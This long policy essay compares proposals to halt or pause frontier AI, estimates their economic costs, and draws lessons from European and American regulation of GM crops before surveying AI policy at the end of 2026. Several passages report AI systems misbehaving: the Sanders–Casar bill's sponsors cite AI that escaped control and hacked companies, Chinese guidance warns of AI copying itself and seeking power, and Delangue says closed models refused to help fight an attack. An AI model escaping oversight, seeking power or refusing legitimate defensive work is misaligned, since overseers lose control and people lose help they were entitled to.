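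*A short summary of AI 2040* argues for restarting AI development rather than pausing it indefinitely, because even a well-run indefinite pause could plausibly collapse within about a decade, and the race would then resume in worse conditions. MIRI's researchers accept that the treaty they propose might fail, but they consider it more dangerous to build expert-level AI first and hope that it will help. The AI 2040 forecasters say that the choice depends on how stable the deal is and how safe it would be to train more capable models early on.

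### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. They announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it later that month, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported. It has not become law. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders' office, individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

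The summary's definition of superintelligence is much broader than MIRI's. It covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill also lists six "precursor" traits, and Reason reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first trait is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research.

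| Design | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty | Large training runs and research into better methods, possibly for decades | Existing models, small new ones and exempted uses |
| Hardwired pause | Production of chips that can train frontier models, for a decade or more | Approved models, on chips made to run them |
| Plan A | All new training at first, then anything above a rising limit | Existing models, then steadily better ones |
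| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently, advanced development until there are rules, and any system with a precursor trait | Perhaps not even today's leading models |

Plan A gives up the least, because better models would still become available after the first pause. The hardwired pause and the MIRI treaty would both keep AI near its present level, but the treaty would also stop a field of research. The bill could cause the greatest loss to people who use AI now, even though its pause might be the shortest.

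### What a halt would cost

AI investment has so far added little to American output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The investment is very large, but most of the money pays for imports. Higher share prices bring the estimated gain to about 0.6%, or a little under $200 billion a year. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

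Most of the cost of a halt would therefore be lost future growth. The most direct estimate is Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), which he wrote to find out how a pause would affect his own shares. In its scenario, an international agency imposes drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028, cutting spending on training by 90% and slowing AI progress to a fifth of its former speed. It estimates that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would immediately fall by 27.8%, a loss of about $20 trillion. AI developers would lose 69% of their value and chip companies 56%. A year later, the index would still be 17.6% below its level before the pause.

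The investor calls some of his assumptions "fairly arbitrary", and he tested how much the main ones mattered.

| Assumption | Lower and higher settings | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the pause | One year, four years | 27.5%, 29.6% |
| Regulation after the pause | Weak, aggressive | 24.5%, 30.3% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training | Low, high | 22.2%, 31.2% |
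| Importance of AI to economic growth | Low, high | 22.5%, 31.8% |

The length of the pause has little effect on shareholders' losses in this model, because they come mainly from slower progress afterwards. Under the middle setting, regulation holds improvement to half its unrestricted rate after the pause. A brief pause that people expected to leave no restrictions behind might cost shareholders much less. All of these figures also assume that investors would otherwise expect economic growth to rise to 30% a year by 2040, and investors who expected less from AI would lose less.

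A reader of a forum version of *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* objected that it seems to confuse the stock market with the economy. Money that leaves AI companies can go into other businesses, and a fall in share prices doesn't destroy factories. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, uses the standard estimate that people spend about two cents less for every dollar their shares lose. At that rate, a $20 trillion loss would reduce spending by $400 billion, or about 1.3% of GDP. That would be roughly a mild recession, unless the fall also set off a financial crisis among companies that had borrowed to build data centres.

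The investor's figure for forgone AI revenue, $112 trillion in present value, is closer to the long-run cost. At the American value of a statistical life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4.8 quadrillion. If Americans bore the whole loss, the pause would have to lower their risk of extinction by about 2.3 percentage points to break even. If everyone on Earth were valued at the same rate, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be enough. Revenue is a rough measure of benefit because customers often gain more than they pay, and some revenue only covers the cost of providing the service.

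The investor later wrote in *Plan A by AI 2040* that Plan A broadly resembles the pause whose cost he had estimated. Nobody has published a similar estimate for the MIRI treaty, which would presumably cost far more because it could last for decades.

### How much safety is worth

One way to judge such sums is to compare them with Jones's estimate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, that comes to $5,000 a year, or more than 5% of American GDP per person. This assumes that the money removes the whole risk. Removing half of it would be worth half as much.

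In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Klement on Investing's *Preventing the Terminator scenario* reports that if spending reduces the risk by 20%, the best amount is 5.9% of GDP a year. This rises to 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

Spending is wasted when the danger is tiny or when money can't reduce it. If the risk over 20 years were 0.01% instead of 1%, removing it completely would be worth only $50 a year to each person. If AI were certain to be safe, or certain to kill everyone whatever researchers did, any spending would be wasted. A halt might help where money alone can't, because some research takes years however many people work on it. But the extra time can also be wasted, as in Gan's model of slower development.

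By Jones's standard, a country could easily afford to lose 1.3% of GDP for a year or two to avoid a serious risk of extinction. Deciding whether to give up decades of rapid growth is harder. The newsletter Platypus Economics explains another of Jones's papers with an example in which AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer if humanity survived, but there would be a one-in-three chance of extinction by then.

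Whether that is a good bet depends on what the extra money is worth. Under a common assumption, each 10% rise in income improves life by the same amount however rich people already are, and the gamble is worth taking. If people eventually have nearly everything that money can buy, more income adds little and they should refuse. Better medicine makes the gamble more attractive again, because even people who don't want more possessions usually want to live longer. (Jones is now on leave from Stanford at Anthropic, but he wrote both papers before he joined.)

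Bostrom takes the medical argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only people alive now, all of whom will eventually die without a medical revolution, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 more years. Building it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below about 97%. If superintelligence only doubled the remaining 40 years, that limit would fall to 50%.

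Waiting might still make superintelligence safer, so building it as soon as possible isn't necessarily best. A year's delay can be worthwhile even if it lowers the risk only slightly, but a long halt has to lower it a great deal. About one in seven people now alive would die during a 20-year halt, so it would have to cut the risk from 20% to about 7% to be worthwhile. Roughly half would die during a 50-year halt, so it could be worthwhile only if the risk today were above 50%. In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before its full use.

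Bostrom's argument is a serious objection to a decades-long halt, unless one thinks the risk is very high, as MIRI's researchers do. It is a weaker objection to Plan A, in which AI starts curing diseases in the 2030s. Bostrom also leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. When he counted them in a 2003 paper, he concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

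### Rivals and cheating

A halt would bring none of these benefits if a rival carried on. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American halt would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but other countries didn't, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Their proposal therefore calls for using export controls and sanctions to put pressure on countries outside the treaty, and for disrupting a dangerous project if those failed, which could mean sabotage or war, as with Iran.

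In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, argues that China would have good reason to agree because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. By the same reasoning, the United States has more to lose, and the forecasters expect the leading American companies to resist. This objection applies more strongly to the Sanders–Casar bill because its pause would start in the United States alone. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause could begin before either was in place.

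A country could also sign an agreement and then cheat. Proponents usually reply that frontier training is hard to hide. The Berkeley professors say a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince everyone that the chips were doing something else. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips from sales records and electricity use. It calculates that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

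These estimates are encouraging, but less so as training gets more efficient each year. To address this, the MIRI treaty would ban research that makes training more efficient, though inspectors would find such research harder to detect than a data centre. The professors instead hope that countries will keep their promises because those countries expect to deal with each other for a long time and would lose more if the agreement collapsed than they would gain by cheating. The professors concede that this works only if leaders are patient.

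### A sudden surge

The collapse of a halt could also be more dangerous if companies had kept buying chips to run existing models, because the first country to leave the agreement could switch all its chips to training. MIRI's researchers considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, so that a country would need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to rely on monitoring instead, because people would lose safe uses of AI if the chips were destroyed. The hardwired pause handles this problem better because new chips would be useless for training, although old ones would remain a danger until their owners retired them.

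Plan A needs another solution because it would build more data centres during the agreement. It would put China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival's army could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to keep them from the other. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's forecasters, accepts that building so many data centres is wise only if this threat is reliable. That is a lot to ask of a government, which would have to destroy some of its most valuable property during a crisis, when it might want that property most.

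### Who would hold the power

Somebody would have to decide which training, chips and models to allow. Under the MIRI treaty, a council initially made up of the United States and China would control the rules, and governments would keep track of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative is worse, since perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. However, an earlier MIRI research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), rates the danger of a lasting bad regime as medium both under a halt and if governments continue to regulate AI lightly. By that assessment, the case for a halt has to rest on the other dangers it reduces.

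The hardwired pause would concentrate power in companies. With no new competitors, the makers of approved models could charge what they liked, and the professors say governments would have to regulate them. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a department that could decide which companies' models may proceed, and Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that politicians would misuse the department. The bill's board of independent experts would only give advice.

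### Bans that catch present systems

Reason's main complaint is that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits, so by the sponsors' own description, anyone who possesses or deploys such a model would break the law. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

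The sponsors see current AI systems as part of the danger. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and hacked other companies. The new department they propose would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model if it made it safe. But nobody can reliably remove one ability from a model and leave the rest intact, and the ability to write software is also useful for AI research.

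MIRI's researchers would also prefer to regulate what a model can do, but they limit the number of calculations used in training because nobody can predict a model's abilities beforehand. Their limit lets existing models stay in use but forbids some harmless new ones. Casar has since moved towards a narrower law, calling in November for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that he thought might win some Republican support. Even that bill would have to define how much help from AI is too much, because the companies already use their models to build the next ones.

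## How societies choose how strict to be

No government has adopted any of these halts, and the countries that lead in AI don't agree even on far milder rules. Such differences are common. Germany and France drew opposite conclusions from the same reactor accidents, and for thirty years Americans have treated genetically modified crops as ordinary food while Europeans have kept them out of their fields. Scholars have tried to explain these choices by national culture, recent disasters, political institutions, the distribution of costs, and rivalry between states. The crops are a good test of these explanations because Americans and Europeans had the same science and similar incomes.

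### Genetically modified crops

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that scientists have inserted or altered in a laboratory. Most of those on the market survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and GM varieties now make up more than 90% of the country's maize, soybeans and cotton. The European Union approved a few early GM crops, then none between 1998 and 2004. Its farmers may now grow only one, an insect-resistant maize grown mainly in Spain and Portugal. In 2015 the EU let each member country refuse even the crops that the EU had approved, and more than half did.

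In 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22%, cut pesticide use by 37% and increased farmers' profits by 68%. The gains were larger in developing countries, so Europe could expect smaller ones. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no evidence that eating GM crops was riskier than eating conventional ones. It also found no sign that GM crops had sped up the growth of American yields, and weeds resistant to the weedkiller used with many of these crops had become a serious problem.

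Researchers at the University of Reading estimated in 2011 that European farmers lost between €443 million and €929 million a year by not growing the crops, or about €1 to €2 for each person in the EU. Emma Kovak and colleagues calculated in 2022 that wider use in Europe could also avoid emissions of 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, mainly because higher European yields would mean less land is cleared elsewhere. At $50 a tonne, the figure used for Germany's reactors, that is worth about $1.7 billion a year.

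Nobody has shown that the restrictions prevented any illness, so by these figures they look like a bad bargain. But they cost each European a few euros a year, too little for most people to notice.

The losses outside Europe could be more serious. Some African governments kept GM crops out partly because they feared losing European customers. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay of Golden Rice, a GM rice that supplies vitamin A. Golden Rice also had technical problems, and India makes its own rules, so Europe is responsible for at most part of that loss.

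### Is Europe more cautious in general?

According to Beinisch's *Book Review* (2012), Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) found that American rules on health, safety and the environment were stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990, and that Europe's then became stricter. This reversal complicates the view, which many people take from GM crops, that Europeans are simply more cautious than Americans.

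*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), a book edited by the law professor Jonathan Wiener and three colleagues, tested this idea on many more risks. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) describe the method in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They collected almost 12,000 entries from published lists of risks, merged the duplicates into 2,878 distinct risks, and drew 100 at random. For each risk, two researchers working separately judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules in each year from 1970 to 2004. They scored a year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was stricter, and 0 for a tie.

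Over the whole period the average score was very close to zero. The 100 risks followed these patterns:

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became stricter relative to the United States | 21 |
| United States became stricter relative to Europe | 14 |
| Back and forth, or some other pattern | 12 |

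The average score shifted slightly towards Europe between the first five years and the last five, rising by 0.12, or by 0.06 when the researchers gave less weight to judgements they were unsure of. A risk that switches completely from American to European leadership goes from −1 to +1, which raises the average of 100 risks by 0.02. The overall shift is therefore equivalent to three to six risks switching completely and the rest not changing. Only five of the 100 risks made the full switch that Vogel describes, and one switched the other way.

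Vogel had chosen prominent cases. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, agree with him about most of them, including GM food, beef hormones, toxic chemicals and climate change. But after 1990 the United States was the stricter side on tobacco, fine soot, terrorism and the danger of catching mad cow disease from donated blood.

The study has weaknesses. For 12 of the 33 risks in the top row, the researchers found no rules on either side and scored a tie, which makes the two sides look more alike. They also compared written rules without checking enforcement, and gave every risk equal weight. Vogel thought a count weighted by importance would show a bigger shift to Europe. Wiener and colleagues answer that tobacco and soot are arguably the most important risks in either book, because they kill so many people, and that both point the other way.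 That is a good answer for familiar hazards, but it doesn't help with a technology whose worst accident hasn't happened yet.

Even so, a general European caution can't explain the treatment of GM crops if there is hardly any general caution to begin with.

### Culture

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people pick out the dangers that threaten the kind of society they want. Later versions of this cultural theory of risk sort people by four outlooks (hierarchical, egalitarian, individualist and fatalist). Egalitarians distrust large companies, so they will tend to see danger in a seed patented by one. Individualists, who value free markets, will tend to see more danger in regulating the seed.

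Surveys give the theory only modest support. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998), in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, gave a standard questionnaire to 1,022 French people and compared their outlooks with their views of 20 risks. The two were correlated, but very weakly, and outlook explained at most 6% of the differences in how dangerous people thought a risk was. Kahan, in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, measures outlooks differently and studies the psychology behind them, such as people's tendency to believe experts who seem to share their values. This approach has been more successful, especially in explaining Americans' disagreements over climate change and guns.

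But every country has egalitarians and individualists, so the theory explains arguments within a country better than differences between countries. Vogel and his critics both reject the simpler explanation of a fixed national temperament, because countries change course too quickly. Germany, for example, extended the lives of its reactors only months before it decided to close them.

### Disasters, voting rules and animal feed

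Vogel gives more weight to public alarm and lost trust, and the timing in Europe is consistent with that explanation. In March 1996 British ministers, who had long insisted that beef was safe, admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people. The first large shipments of American GM soybeans arrived that autumn. The disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but Europeans had just learned not to trust official assurances about food, while Americans had been through no comparable scandal.

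Another part of Vogel's explanation fits the evidence less well. He argues that American regulation weakened after 1990 partly because officials had begun to require cost-benefit analysis. Wiener and colleagues point out that Presidents Carter and Reagan had ordered such analysis at least a decade earlier, and that the EU began using it too, in 2001.

The effect of distrust on policy also depends on how new products are approved. In Europe, member governments vote on whether a company can sell a new GM crop, and they seldom reach the large majority needed to approve or reject it. Applications to grow crops can then wait for years, and the crops can't be planted in the meantime. The American government decided in 1986 that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough, so a new crop usually goes ahead unless an agency finds a specific problem, and a deadlock doesn't stop it.

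The distribution of costs explains why the EU refuses to grow GM crops but still imports them. People who were mainly afraid of the genes would object to both. Refusing to grow GM crops costs European farmers fairly little. But the EU imports about 30 million tonnes of soya a year to feed its animals, most of it genetically modified, and refusing those imports would make meat and milk much more expensive.

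Protecting European farmers from competition may have been another motive. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU's delays had broken trade rules. The ruling hardly changed what European farmers grow. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, examined protectionism along with political systems, legal systems, public perceptions and the real size of each danger. They found that none of the five explained the whole pattern, and concluded that the circumstances of the particular risk matter more than broad national differences.

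These explanations account for the rules on GM crops best in combination. A food scandal made people distrustful, the voting rules turned that distrust into a near-ban, and farmers' need for feed limited how far it went.

### Europe changes course on gene editing

Gene editing usually makes small changes to a plant's own DNA instead of adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that edited plants fell under the strict GM rules. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to relax those rules for many edited plants, after reaching a deal with member governments the previous December.

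The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that the law divides genomic plants into two categories. Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials verify them, though seed bags must carry a label. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment and a permit, and member countries may still ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use either kind. The rules will apply from 2028 at the earliest.

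Europeans now have more to gain from genetically altered crops. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), the benefits will include plants that tolerate drought and pests, less dependence on imports, more competitive farms, and foods such as low-gluten wheat, which benefits the people who eat it. Parliament also insisted that plants which tolerate weedkillers or make insecticide can't count as conventional, however small the genetic change. The EU has therefore loosened its rules but kept its objection to the two traits found in the American crops that Europeans refused in the 1990s.

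### Frontier AI at the end of 2026

Wiener and colleagues warn against mistaking political talk for actual policy. The warning also applies to AI, because leaders' statements about it are a poor guide to what their governments have enacted.

| | What leaders say | In force | Planned or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The danger is a "hoax" | Chip export controls, and some state laws | A federal law on the largest models |
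| China | AI must stay under human control, but calls to slow down are "fearmongering" | Security reviews and labelling rules for public AI services | A binding safety standard for AI agents, and a general AI law |
| European Union | Riskier systems need stricter rules | Safety duties for the most capable models, enforceable since August 2026 | Rules for high-risk uses, now due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
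| Britain | The world must "draw a line in the sand" | Voluntary testing by a government institute | An international compact, due in November 2027 |

The EU has the strictest general AI law. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*). But in July an amendment set later deadlines for the law's rules on AI in areas such as hiring and policing (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

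In the United States, the president's words on AI do not match his administration's actions. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Yet three months earlier his Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Congress has passed no law on frontier safety. As with GM crops, deadlock favours the default, and because a frontier model needs no federal licence, companies can release new ones while Congress argues.

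Some states have acted instead. California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. The White House has tried to stop such laws with an executive order, a proposed framework and a draft agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The White House also helped defeat a Republican's bill in Utah by calling it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

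Companies want a single national rule because complying with many different ones would cost them money. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry estimate that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the industry group assumed rather than measured.

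China's government takes the danger from AI more seriously in its official documents than Trump does in his speeches. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes guidance from 2024 in which officials said that a future AI might copy itself, gather resources and seek power. In a May 2026 policy, the government told developers to get better at detecting and blocking misbehaviour by AI agents, according to The Standard's article of the same title. But most of this is guidance, and AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable for the broader safety standards. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) explains that the rules officials enforced in 2026 were largely about labelling AI-generated content.

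### Why Washington and Beijing both refuse to slow down

When Amodei called for pacing AI development in September, the American and Chinese governments both rejected the idea, and each pointed to the other. Trump said that the United States had to beat China and that warnings about AI might be serving China's interests, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused those calling for a slowdown of fearmongering. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a state newspaper, *China Daily*, which called the American executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, which gave the newspaper some grounds for suspicion.

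Rivalry explains this refusal better than culture or ignorance. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks. Both governments have been quicker to restrict what their rival can obtain than what their own companies may build. On 16 November the United States moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries. A month earlier, China had proposed its own export controls on AI technology and required exporters to register immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

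Commercial interests can weaken even these controls. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None of the chips had shipped by then.

People drew opposite lessons from the same accident, the July attack on Hugging Face. It helped persuade Amodei that AI was advancing too fast. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that the greater danger was control of AI by a few companies. He told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help his team fight the attack, so the team used an open Chinese one. Each man's conclusion suited his business, since Amodei's company sells closed models and Delangue's hosts open ones.

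### The autumn talks and the Manchester Compact

At their first AI dialogue with China, in September, the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The two sides then agreed to set up a communication channel and to meet again in November, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

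After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. The promise restricts little, since neither army is known to want a machine to start a war by itself, and it doesn't slow the development of any model.

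Britain has asked for more. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 countries to sign when Britain hosts their summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
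- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But no British law makes developers submit to the institute's tests, and the four aims are closer to disclosure and inspection than to pacing. Britain may find it easier than the United States or China to ask for restraint, because most of the profits from frontier AI go to companies elsewhere.

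### Where public opinion and policy part

Public fear alone does not determine how strict a country's AI rules are. The United States does not have some of the world's strictest rules, although its public is among the most worried. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 34% of adults in the typical country were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50% each, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. In a Gallup poll the same year, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

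Pew did not survey China, but a 2024 Ipsos poll found that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Online polls in China reach mostly educated city dwellers, and some people may not want to criticise a technology their government promotes. Still, the gap is very large, and China is the one of the two countries with national rules on AI services, even though its public is more optimistic. All these polls came before the attack on Hugging Face, so people may be more worried now.

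People also trust some regulators more than others. In the typical country in Pew's survey, 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI well, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own government to do it and 47% did not.

A worried public can have little influence if it votes on other issues, while companies with a lot to lose lobby on every bill. That may be changing in the United States. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

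Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest AI models. Lau and colleagues report that her version would let stricter state laws stand and require audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Trump could veto it. Democrats would need Republican votes to override him, since they will hold about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of two-thirds in each.
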